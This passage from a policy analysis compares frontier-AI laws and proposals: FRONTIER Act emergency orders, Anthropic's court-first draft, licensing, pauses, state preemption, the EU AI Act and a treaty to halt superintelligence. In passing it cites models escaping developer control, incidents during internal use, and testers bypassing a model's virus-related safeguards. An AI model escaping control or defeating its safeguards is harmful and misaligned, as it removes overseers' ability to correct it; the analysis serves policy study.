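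| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that asks sooner gets an earlier decision, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Final orders can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

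Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. If a developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

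### How well the procedure protects both sides

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the Secretary can pick the hearing officer. If the developer sues, it must persuade a federal judge in Washington that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies under that test. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it.

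Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority. It doesn't clearly cover a company's claim that officials issued a particular order to punish its politics. After what happened to Anthropic, sponsors should add that claim to the exception.

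The bill also defines the trigger loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. An official could argue that if a model has such a risk today, the risk counts as "present" even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, but the sponsors could define an imminent risk as one likely to cause harm before the developer could correct the problem.

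Anyone who defies an order faces a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 7% of each day's revenue. Its executives are more likely to worry about the criminal penalty, which is up to 10 years in prison for a person who wilfully breaks an order. The AI Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order but has no prison term.

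The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy of every order and a report twice a year. These duties would have quickly exposed an episode like the one in June, at least to the committees that receive the papers, but they would not give Congress a vote. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to cancel an executive action. It could, however, write the bill so that renewals stop after six months unless it passes a law to extend them.

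To prevent a repeat of what happened in June, the bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. But officials could still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as keeping a technology from China. A stronger clause would require them to publish their reasons and let a judge review whether those were the real ones.

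Representative Trahan's revised version keeps a power to block dangerous models but leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face federal and state orders at the same time. California may soon be able to issue such orders under AB 1, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She describes it in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) as letting the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release.

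### Anthropic's draft and the role of judges

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference between the bills is that, under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model.

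Hashim explains why the draft angered safety advocates. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. The draft would also stop other federal agencies, state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that an order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

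He seems to be right. Without the draft, a state court could at least consider an ordinary claim that a model endangers the public, and the Commerce Department could use export controls. The draft would replace both routes with a slower one.

There is still a reasonable case for involving a judge early. Anthropic had lost two products to an order it had little chance to contest, and would naturally want a court between it and the Commerce Department. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, described the motive less kindly, saying Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether government could enforce rules on everyone. Hashim, though critical of the draft overall, prefers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

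Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to drop the requirement to go to court first.

Congress could borrow from both bills. A federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it usually lasts no more than 14 days. An emergency order against a model could work the same way, taking effect at once and lapsing after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge should weigh the danger of lifting the order against the harm of keeping it. Officials could then act within hours, and a company facing a groundless order would lose two weeks instead of six and a half.

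### A licence before release

An emergency power lets a developer release a model unless the government objects, while a licensing law, such as Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, makes the developer wait for the government's approval. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal supported licensing in 2023. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

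Licensing works best when officials would otherwise notice a danger too late. The developer has to produce evidence that the model is safe, so a lack of evidence keeps the model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary needs evidence to justify an order, so a model can stay on the market when evidence is lacking.

The weakness of licensing is that it stops many safe models. Suppose an agency reviews 200 models, and only one is dangerous. Its tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time but also wrongly flag 5% of safe ones:

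199 × 5% ≈ 10 safe models flagged

The agency would delay about ten safe models for each dangerous one it might catch. That could still be worthwhile if the delays were short and the disaster it might prevent was large enough. But officials have a reason to make the delays long. If they approve a model that helps to kill people, everyone will know who approved it, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed model may never know that the delay hurt them.

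A deadline for decisions would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking models by doing nothing. Companies planning a large merger in the United States, for example, must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. A similar rule for models would let a dangerous one through if the agency missed the deadline, so Congress would need to fund the agency before imposing the deadline. Developers would also need written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal to someone outside the agency.

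A licence required only for release does not cover the earlier period when only the company is using the model, which is when the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began. A licensing law could cover this period by requiring the company to get permission before giving a model access to the internet or the company's training code.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth would apply to a company's whole research programme, so CAISI could use them even if no single model looked dangerous.

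Choosing what to measure is the hard part. If the limit depends on test scores, a company could submit a weaker model for testing and keep using a better one in private. If it depends on the share of research that AI does, companies could count that share differently.

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would regulate computing power instead. According to Newsweek, developers would report every month how they divide their computing resources among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risks.

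An outsider can check computing power more easily than capability, but a limit set as a percentage of a company's chips lets research grow as the company buys more. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for research. A rule that research may use only 20% of its chips would cut that to 20,000. If the company then doubled its stock of chips, the same rule would allow 40,000, more than it used before the rule. Only a limit set as a fixed number of chips would prevent this, and better algorithms would still let the company do more research with each chip.

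Officials would also find it hard to tell whether they had set the limit correctly, because if nothing went wrong, the limit might have prevented a disaster or been unnecessary. A short-term limit that officials must justify again every few months, like the FRONTIER Act's final orders, would be easier to correct than an open-ended one.

### One model under three bills

A hypothetical case shows how the three federal approaches differ. It assumes that each is fully in force, with enough staff to apply it. A very large developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. The company has used the model internally since March, and the share of development work that AI completes without human review has risen from 20% to 60% in that time. On 1 May, outside testers bypass the model's safeguards and find that it gives useful help with a dangerous virus in 3 of 100 attempts. The company says it can block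 such requests and still launch on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on how the company's licensed verifier (IVO) describes the danger. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk on 1 May, it must tell the Secretary by 4 May. If the Secretary then issued a provisional order on 6 May, the company could ask for a hearing as late as 16 May and get a decision by 15 June. The order would lapse on 20 June unless a final order replaced it, and a final order issued that day would last until 18 September. But if the IVO finds weak safeguards but no imminent danger, it writes a report, the company replies, and the launch can probably go ahead.

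Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the company can't launch on 1 June without a licence. To get one, it has to persuade officials that its safeguards will hold, even if nobody has proved that the danger is imminent.

Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test the model against the government's standard, so the company's confidence would count for less. It is also the only one of the three aimed directly at the jump from 20% to 60%. CAISI could require that people review more of the work, or it could limit the next increase in capability.

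| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The Secretary, to issue an order | The developer, to get a licence | The developer, to meet the standard; CAISI, to limit growth |
| Launch on 1 June | Goes ahead unless the Secretary acts | Waits for a licence | Depends on the government's tests |
| Internal use | An emergency order can stop it | A release licence alone doesn't stop it | CAISI can require more human oversight |
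| Faster automated research | Not a reason for an order by itself | Not covered by a release licence alone | CAISI can limit the growth in capability |
| If officials do nothing | The model comes out | The model stays in, unless the law sets a deadline | No limit on growth applies |

The last row matters most if officials aren't neutral. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who favours the company can allow the release of a dangerous model by never issuing an order, while a licensing agency that dislikes the company can block a safe model by never deciding. The SAFE AI draft would also have come too late for a model developed soon after the law passed, because most of its measures take 18 months to begin.

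### Pauses and bans

The strictest proposals would stop some kinds of AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body sets rules, and would ban superintelligence. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that state lawmakers had introduced a package on 7 December that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans.

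With a ban, the legislature makes the decision in advance, so no official has to judge each model. This protects companies against favouritism, but it may leave them with no order to appeal. A company could then only argue that its work fell outside the ban's definition or that the law was invalid.

The effect of a ban would therefore depend mostly on how the law defines what is banned. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work, so a ban on superintelligence needs a substitute that an inspector can measure, such as a limit on training compute. A moratorium on self-improving AI would stop ordinary work at every large developer if it covered all use of AI to help build AI. By May 2026, AI systems already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code. Lawmakers could instead prohibit AI from choosing research directions or starting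 large experiments without a person's approval. Companies could still break this rule unnoticed, since a person may click "approve" without reading.

### Pacing the Frontier

Many people inside the industry want government to be able to slow development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement published in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people control the pace of automated AI research.

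Signatories of the 2026 statement wanted the means to slow down, a more modest request than a pause. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and none of the leading developers announced one. Some signatories of the 2026 statement ran the companies that would have to slow down. People could sign it even if they disagreed about whether to slow down at all, so legislators shouldn't cite it as support for a moratorium.

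Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would meet part of the request. CAISI would ask companies for figures on unreviewed work, track how well AI systems do AI research, and test them for this ability before release. The bill gives nobody the power to slow development, but Congress would at least learn whether such a power was becoming necessary.

Others have asked for more since then. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that governments would need to define "the safe frontier" in law in 2027, and Microsoft published a paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the two California bills, thought full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stressed that the timing was uncertain.

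### Whether slowing down would help

The best reason to slow down is that safety research, testing and legislation all take time, and automated AI research could leave less of it. A company that finds a problem in one model may already be training the next. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time well and other developers don't cancel out the gain.

Verification is easier for some limits than for others. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for. Automated research is harder to see, because the same chips can run experiments one hour and serve customers the next. A halt to large training runs alone could also lead to a sudden jump later. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then over a one-year halt:

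2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

The first training run after the halt could achieve what would have taken nearly three times as much compute before it. This is an argument for limiting research as well as training, or for ending a halt in steps.

Foreign competition limits how long one country can slow development alone. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models, and they would overtake American companies if an American pause lasted longer than the American lead. A shorter pause would shrink that lead but might still be worthwhile if it prevented an accident. Competition is a weaker objection to a pause if other countries agree to the same limits and can check each other's compliance.

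Critics worry that a slowdown would concentrate power. The leading companies could keep selling their existing models while newcomers waited, and the officials who granted exceptions would gain enormous influence over the industry. Developing AI at full speed could also concentrate power. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the first company to reach that point may pull far ahead of everyone else, including its government. Limiting only the few largest developers would reduce the risk that a slowdown concentrates power, as long as officials couldn't grant secret exceptions.

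Delay also does harm that is easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims. Suppose new treatments developed with AI would save 100,000 lives a year. A six-month pause that delayed all of them would lead to about 50,000 deaths. The pause would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster killing a million people by five percentage points, since 5% of a million is also 50,000. On these figures, someone who thinks it would lower that chance by only one percentage point should oppose it. Limiting the pause to automated AI research, and allowing medical uses of existing models to continue, would reduce the number of deaths from delay considerably.

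Legislators considering a pause also have to decide what it would be for. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed on safety precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The halt worked partly because the scientists knew what they needed to decide and could decide it fairly quickly. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it took three years to agree on a way to review them.

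A pause in AI development of a year or two would allow time to improve security for model weights and build working isolation for internal tests. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a highly capable model reliably safe, so a pause that waited for this might never end, and one with a fixed end date might end before anyone had learned enough. A pause bill should therefore state what has to happen before development can resume, fund that work, and specify what happens if it isn't finished when the pause is due to end.

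## Dividing authority between states, national governments and international bodies

A frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a government that blocks or delays that model affects people who had no vote in the decision. Within the United States, Congress can settle who decides by overriding state laws or protecting them. No international body can do the same to national laws, so limits on AI that cross borders depend on agreements between governments that don't trust each other.

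### Three ways to treat state law

A federal law can replace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. It can instead set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage. Or it can leave the subject to the states.

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue might be subject to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress replaced those laws with the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour incident reports, the company would report to one federal office instead of three states. If Congress instead made the 72-hour deadline a minimum standard that states could exceed, California's 15-day limit would no longer matter, but the company would still have to file with each state unless that state accepted the federal report, as California's law allows. Illinois's audit requirement would also remain. If Congress created only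 an emergency power, the company's existing duties wouldn't change, and other states could add to them.

Congress compromised between state and federal control of car emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, California can get federal permission to set stricter rules than the national ones. Other states can copy California's rules but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards. The permissions depend on continued support in Washington, though, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel three that California had received.

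### The federal dispute since 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. President Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

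An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. One of the order's legal theories was that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere, so the theory looks weak against a law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike. The order didn't deter the three states with frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and Illinois enacted SB 315 later in 2026.

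The White House sent Congress its proposal in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would have limited state regulation of AI development but preserved some state powers to protect consumers.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, proposed a "federalization" that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. Roll Call reported that this would have displaced the three frontier laws and a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling." The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing it as written, but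 thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would preempt state law on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The group Public Knowledge dropped its objections and backed the bill after preemption was narrowed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit on preemption, which would make the states' smaller loss of authority permanent.

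The table gives the most likely reading of each text, though courts could disagree. AB 1 and SB 27 are California bills introduced in December 2026.

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced permanently, if the sponsors' reading is right |
| Whistleblower protection in the frontier laws | Displaced for three years | Survives |
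| Summaries of training data | Displaced for three years | Survive, unless they concern catastrophic risk |
| Rules on how companies offer chatbots to children | Mostly survive | Survive |
| AB 1's power to suspend training | Displaced for three years | Unclear |
| SB 27's limits on computing for research | Displaced for three years | Unclear |
| SB 27's monthly reports on computing | Displaced for three years | Displaced |

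Two entries are marked "unclear" because the July bill makes its emergency procedure exclusive only for federal officials. A developer could still argue that a state order obstructs the federal scheme, and a judge would have to decide.

The July clause has other drafting problems. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations." The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets, but a state could argue that "new" covers only duties created after the federal law. The clause also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal law to cover. A state could not require the developer of a cheap but dangerous model to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it either.

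The bill also does not delay preemption, even though large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework under the federal law. During that year, they might have no enforceable framework. Congress could fix this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins, and only for the companies that the federal duty covers.

State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law, but a federal lawsuit against a very large developer over its verification duties would pause any state lawsuit over the same violations. A federal administration friendly to the company could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one of its own.

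Of the later texts, the Senate negotiators' draft, which Stan described in September, would override state AI laws, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger ones in place. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election, but thinks the election could possibly bring a federal standard.

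### Whether the state laws conflict

The three frontier laws don't appear to conflict in the strict sense, where obeying one law means breaking another. They have the same thresholds and, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, the same focus on transparency. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy the strictest version of each duty.

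State laws duplicate some of each other's requirements. New York and Illinois, for example, both require large developers to keep ownership and business information on file with the state. The cost of duplication matters most to the smallest companies covered. If ten states each added duties costing $2 million a year, the $20 million total would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. A shared form accepted by every state would remove much of this cost without federal preemption.

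The case for a single standard is much stronger for powers to stop or slow a model. A developer can send California an extra report without affecting anyone in Ohio, but it can't train a model more slowly for Californians alone. If California suspended a training run, people across the country would lose any benefits the model might have brought, and most of them couldn't vote against the officials responsible. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign rivals that a state emergency office lacks. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters defended the FRONTIER Act as a source of clear, uniform standards.

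However, the states have passed laws and Congress hasn't. They have also improved on each other's work. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and the July federal bill includes versions of both. State officials provide a second check if a president's appointees favour a particular company. A bad state law is also usually easier to repeal than a bad federal one.

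States work less well as policy laboratories for frontier AI than for schools or health care. A company will often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which leaves no developers under the weaker rule for comparison. Most incident reports are also confidential, so other states may learn little about what a law achieved.

Federal minimum standards seem the better choice for disclosure, reporting and whistleblower protection. A single national authority would be better for emergency orders and limits on the pace of research, but only once it exists and has staff, because preempting state powers before then would leave nobody able to act.

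### Models trained abroad or released to everyone

The FRONTIER Act covers any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," which on paper includes a Chinese company whose model Americans use. But a fine would be hard to collect if the company has no office, staff or money in the United States. Legislators then have to act through American businesses, for instance by forbidding cloud companies to host the model or government contractors to use it. The bill's emergency orders also bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer, which might include an American host.

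None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Someone who downloads a copy and runs it on their own computers is acting independently. A legislature can regulate the websites that distribute the files, require cloud companies to identify customers who rent many chips, and punish harmful uses. It can also fund better defences, which help wherever the model came from. It can't prevent a release in another country without that country's help.

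### The EU's reach over foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and inform the office. Open-weight developers don't need a representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

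The Commission can fine a developer, restrict its model or order the model's withdrawal from the EU. A developer can avoid the duties by staying out of the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes responsible for the model. This prevents a simple evasion, but the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

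European law can also affect the AI models Americans use. Companies test and secure a model before any customer uses it, so a company that does this work for Europe has done it for customers everywhere. But some companies withhold products from Europe instead. In 2024, Meta kept a new model that handled both images and text out of the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation there.

EU institutions have also relaxed part of the Act. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the institutions postponed the duties on high-risk uses by 16 months, but the delay gives frontier developers no extra time to meet their own duties.

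### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first AI treaty intended to be legally binding. Its parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in another suitable way.

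Parties must also have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, give people a way to challenge violations, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security. Most research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use. Parties report to each other on what they have done, but no court or inspectorate enforces the treaty.

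The convention takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025, the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and others had signed, but none had ratified. Signing only obliges a government not to undermine the treaty's purpose. Even if every signatory ratified it, the research exemption would leave out much of the internal testing that went wrong at AI companies in 2026.

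### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments met often in 2026 but agreed on little that affects frontier developers. The table draws on Tanner and colleagues and, for the last row, on the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026).

| Meeting | What came of it |
|---|---|
| G7, Évian, 15–17 June | Nine declarations, with commitments to protect children online and act together against AI-generated sexual abuse material |
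| Pax Silica, Washington, 25–26 June | Ten new members of a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | A first discussion among all 193 member states, with a second session due in May 2027 |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| G20, Chapel Hill, 2 September | A voluntary pledge to invest in training workers |

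The G7 already had a voluntary system, known as the Hiroshima process, for AI companies to report on their safety practices. Officials updated it in May, but the leaders didn't mention it in their texts at Évian.

In Geneva, a UN panel of 40 scientists presented its first report and deliberately made no policy recommendations. In the consultations beforehand, governments gave priority to building their own AI capacity and most other participants to safety, which helps to explain why agreement on safety is slow. Tanner and colleagues add that the UN has authorised only one more session of the dialogue.

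The United States and China were building separate groups of partners, though they had agreed on one point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't provide for inspections or limit what either country may develop.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a strict treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the danger of extinction high enough to justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade or pressure other countries to join. Those two matter most because they have about 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's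 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban another training run that large. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

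To check compliance, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. They would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones.

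A rough calculation shows what the 16-chip limit achieves. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

Someone with a hidden cluster of this size could easily cheat on a small scale, passing the 10^22 threshold in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24.

That protection would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After ten years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take:

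10^24 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^19

The hidden cluster could do that in about 45 minutes. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the people with the necessary skills. The proposal puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

This is probably the weakest part of the plan. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. AI research needs even less equipment. Counting researchers also helps less once AI systems can do the research. The proposal assumes the halt begins before AI can substantially automate its own development, and acknowledges that controls would otherwise have to cover how people use existing models. By August 2026 Claude was already leading about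 a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, so AI may be close to that point or already past it.

The plan also leaves large numbers of chips in place so that people can keep using current AI. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over 30,000 chips as fast as the H100 could pass the treaty's limit in about a day and the American threshold in about three months. Other countries would have to notice, agree on a response and act within weeks. The proposal allows for sanctions and then unspecified measures to disrupt the project, but it is hard to see who would use them against the United States or China.

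Above all, the treaty depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify giving up a race each hopes to win. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this political will doesn't exist, that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty, and that governments could abuse its surveillance. But they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than the treaty would.

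A good argument for making any long halt in AI development international is that a country acting alone would gain little. Some of its proponents estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without other countries might last a couple of years.

The proposal also includes a gradual route, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A legislature could begin by requiring owners of large chip clusters to register them, funding research on how inspectors could verify what chips are being used for, and authorising officials to exchange incident warnings with other governments, including China's. These steps would be useful even if no treaty followed, because national regulators need the same information to enforce their own laws.

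## Passing a law and keeping it current

Sponsors of a frontier AI bill have to win over two chambers and then a governor or president, and they usually make concessions to each. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two such bills within two years, and only the second became law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before training a model, according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025). Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess its risks and apply reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

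SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when the state Senate passed it 37–0. Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, after Governor Newsom's expert group had reported, so he could present them as that group's advice. About a week before the session ended, he narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists most of the changes in this table.

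| Subject | Earlier versions in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that triggers the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a department's advice |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
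| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |
| What counts as one catastrophe | An "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |

The bill became stricter in only one of these respects, the number of deaths or injuries. The change in the last row created the possible gap for large numbers of small thefts by AI agents, which the word "scheme" would have easily covered.

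Sponsors who are short of votes should concede on penalties before they concede on reporting requirements. A later legislature can easily raise a fine, but it may never learn that it needs to if nobody has to report stolen model weights.

People outside the negotiations can't tell how many of the concessions were necessary, or which ones persuaded Newsom to sign the bill on 29 September 2025. Anthropic supported the final version. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

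### How New York amended its law

In New York, the hardest bargaining came after the legislature voted. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in the state. The 2026 amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained an oversight office.

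This practice kept New York's sponsors from losing a year to a veto, as Wiener did, but they still had to accept most of what the governor wanted. Both states ended up with disclosure laws that contain no safety standard for models. Sponsors elsewhere should find out what their governor will sign before they spend months negotiating with everyone else.

### Why the 2023 forums produced no statute

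Senator Schumer's nine forums in 2023 didn't lead to a comprehensive AI law. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame his decision to hold them in private. They had asked him in June 2023 to open the meetings, and they argue that without public hearings, neither journalists nor voters understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

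The secrecy of the forums was probably a minor reason that they led to no comprehensive statute. Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one in May at which OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for licensing, and those did not lead to one either. A more important reason was that the forums ended in a roadmap instead of a bill. Several committees then had to write their own bills in an election year, and most of these would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Even narrower bipartisan bills failed, including ones on deceptive election material and personal data. Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint about access is more persuasive, because executives could make claims to senators that outsiders had no chance to correct.

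Congress had many bills by September 2026, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none had a critical mass of support. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police," and President Trump called the issue a "hoax." Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wasn't part of the talks on the main Senate draft.

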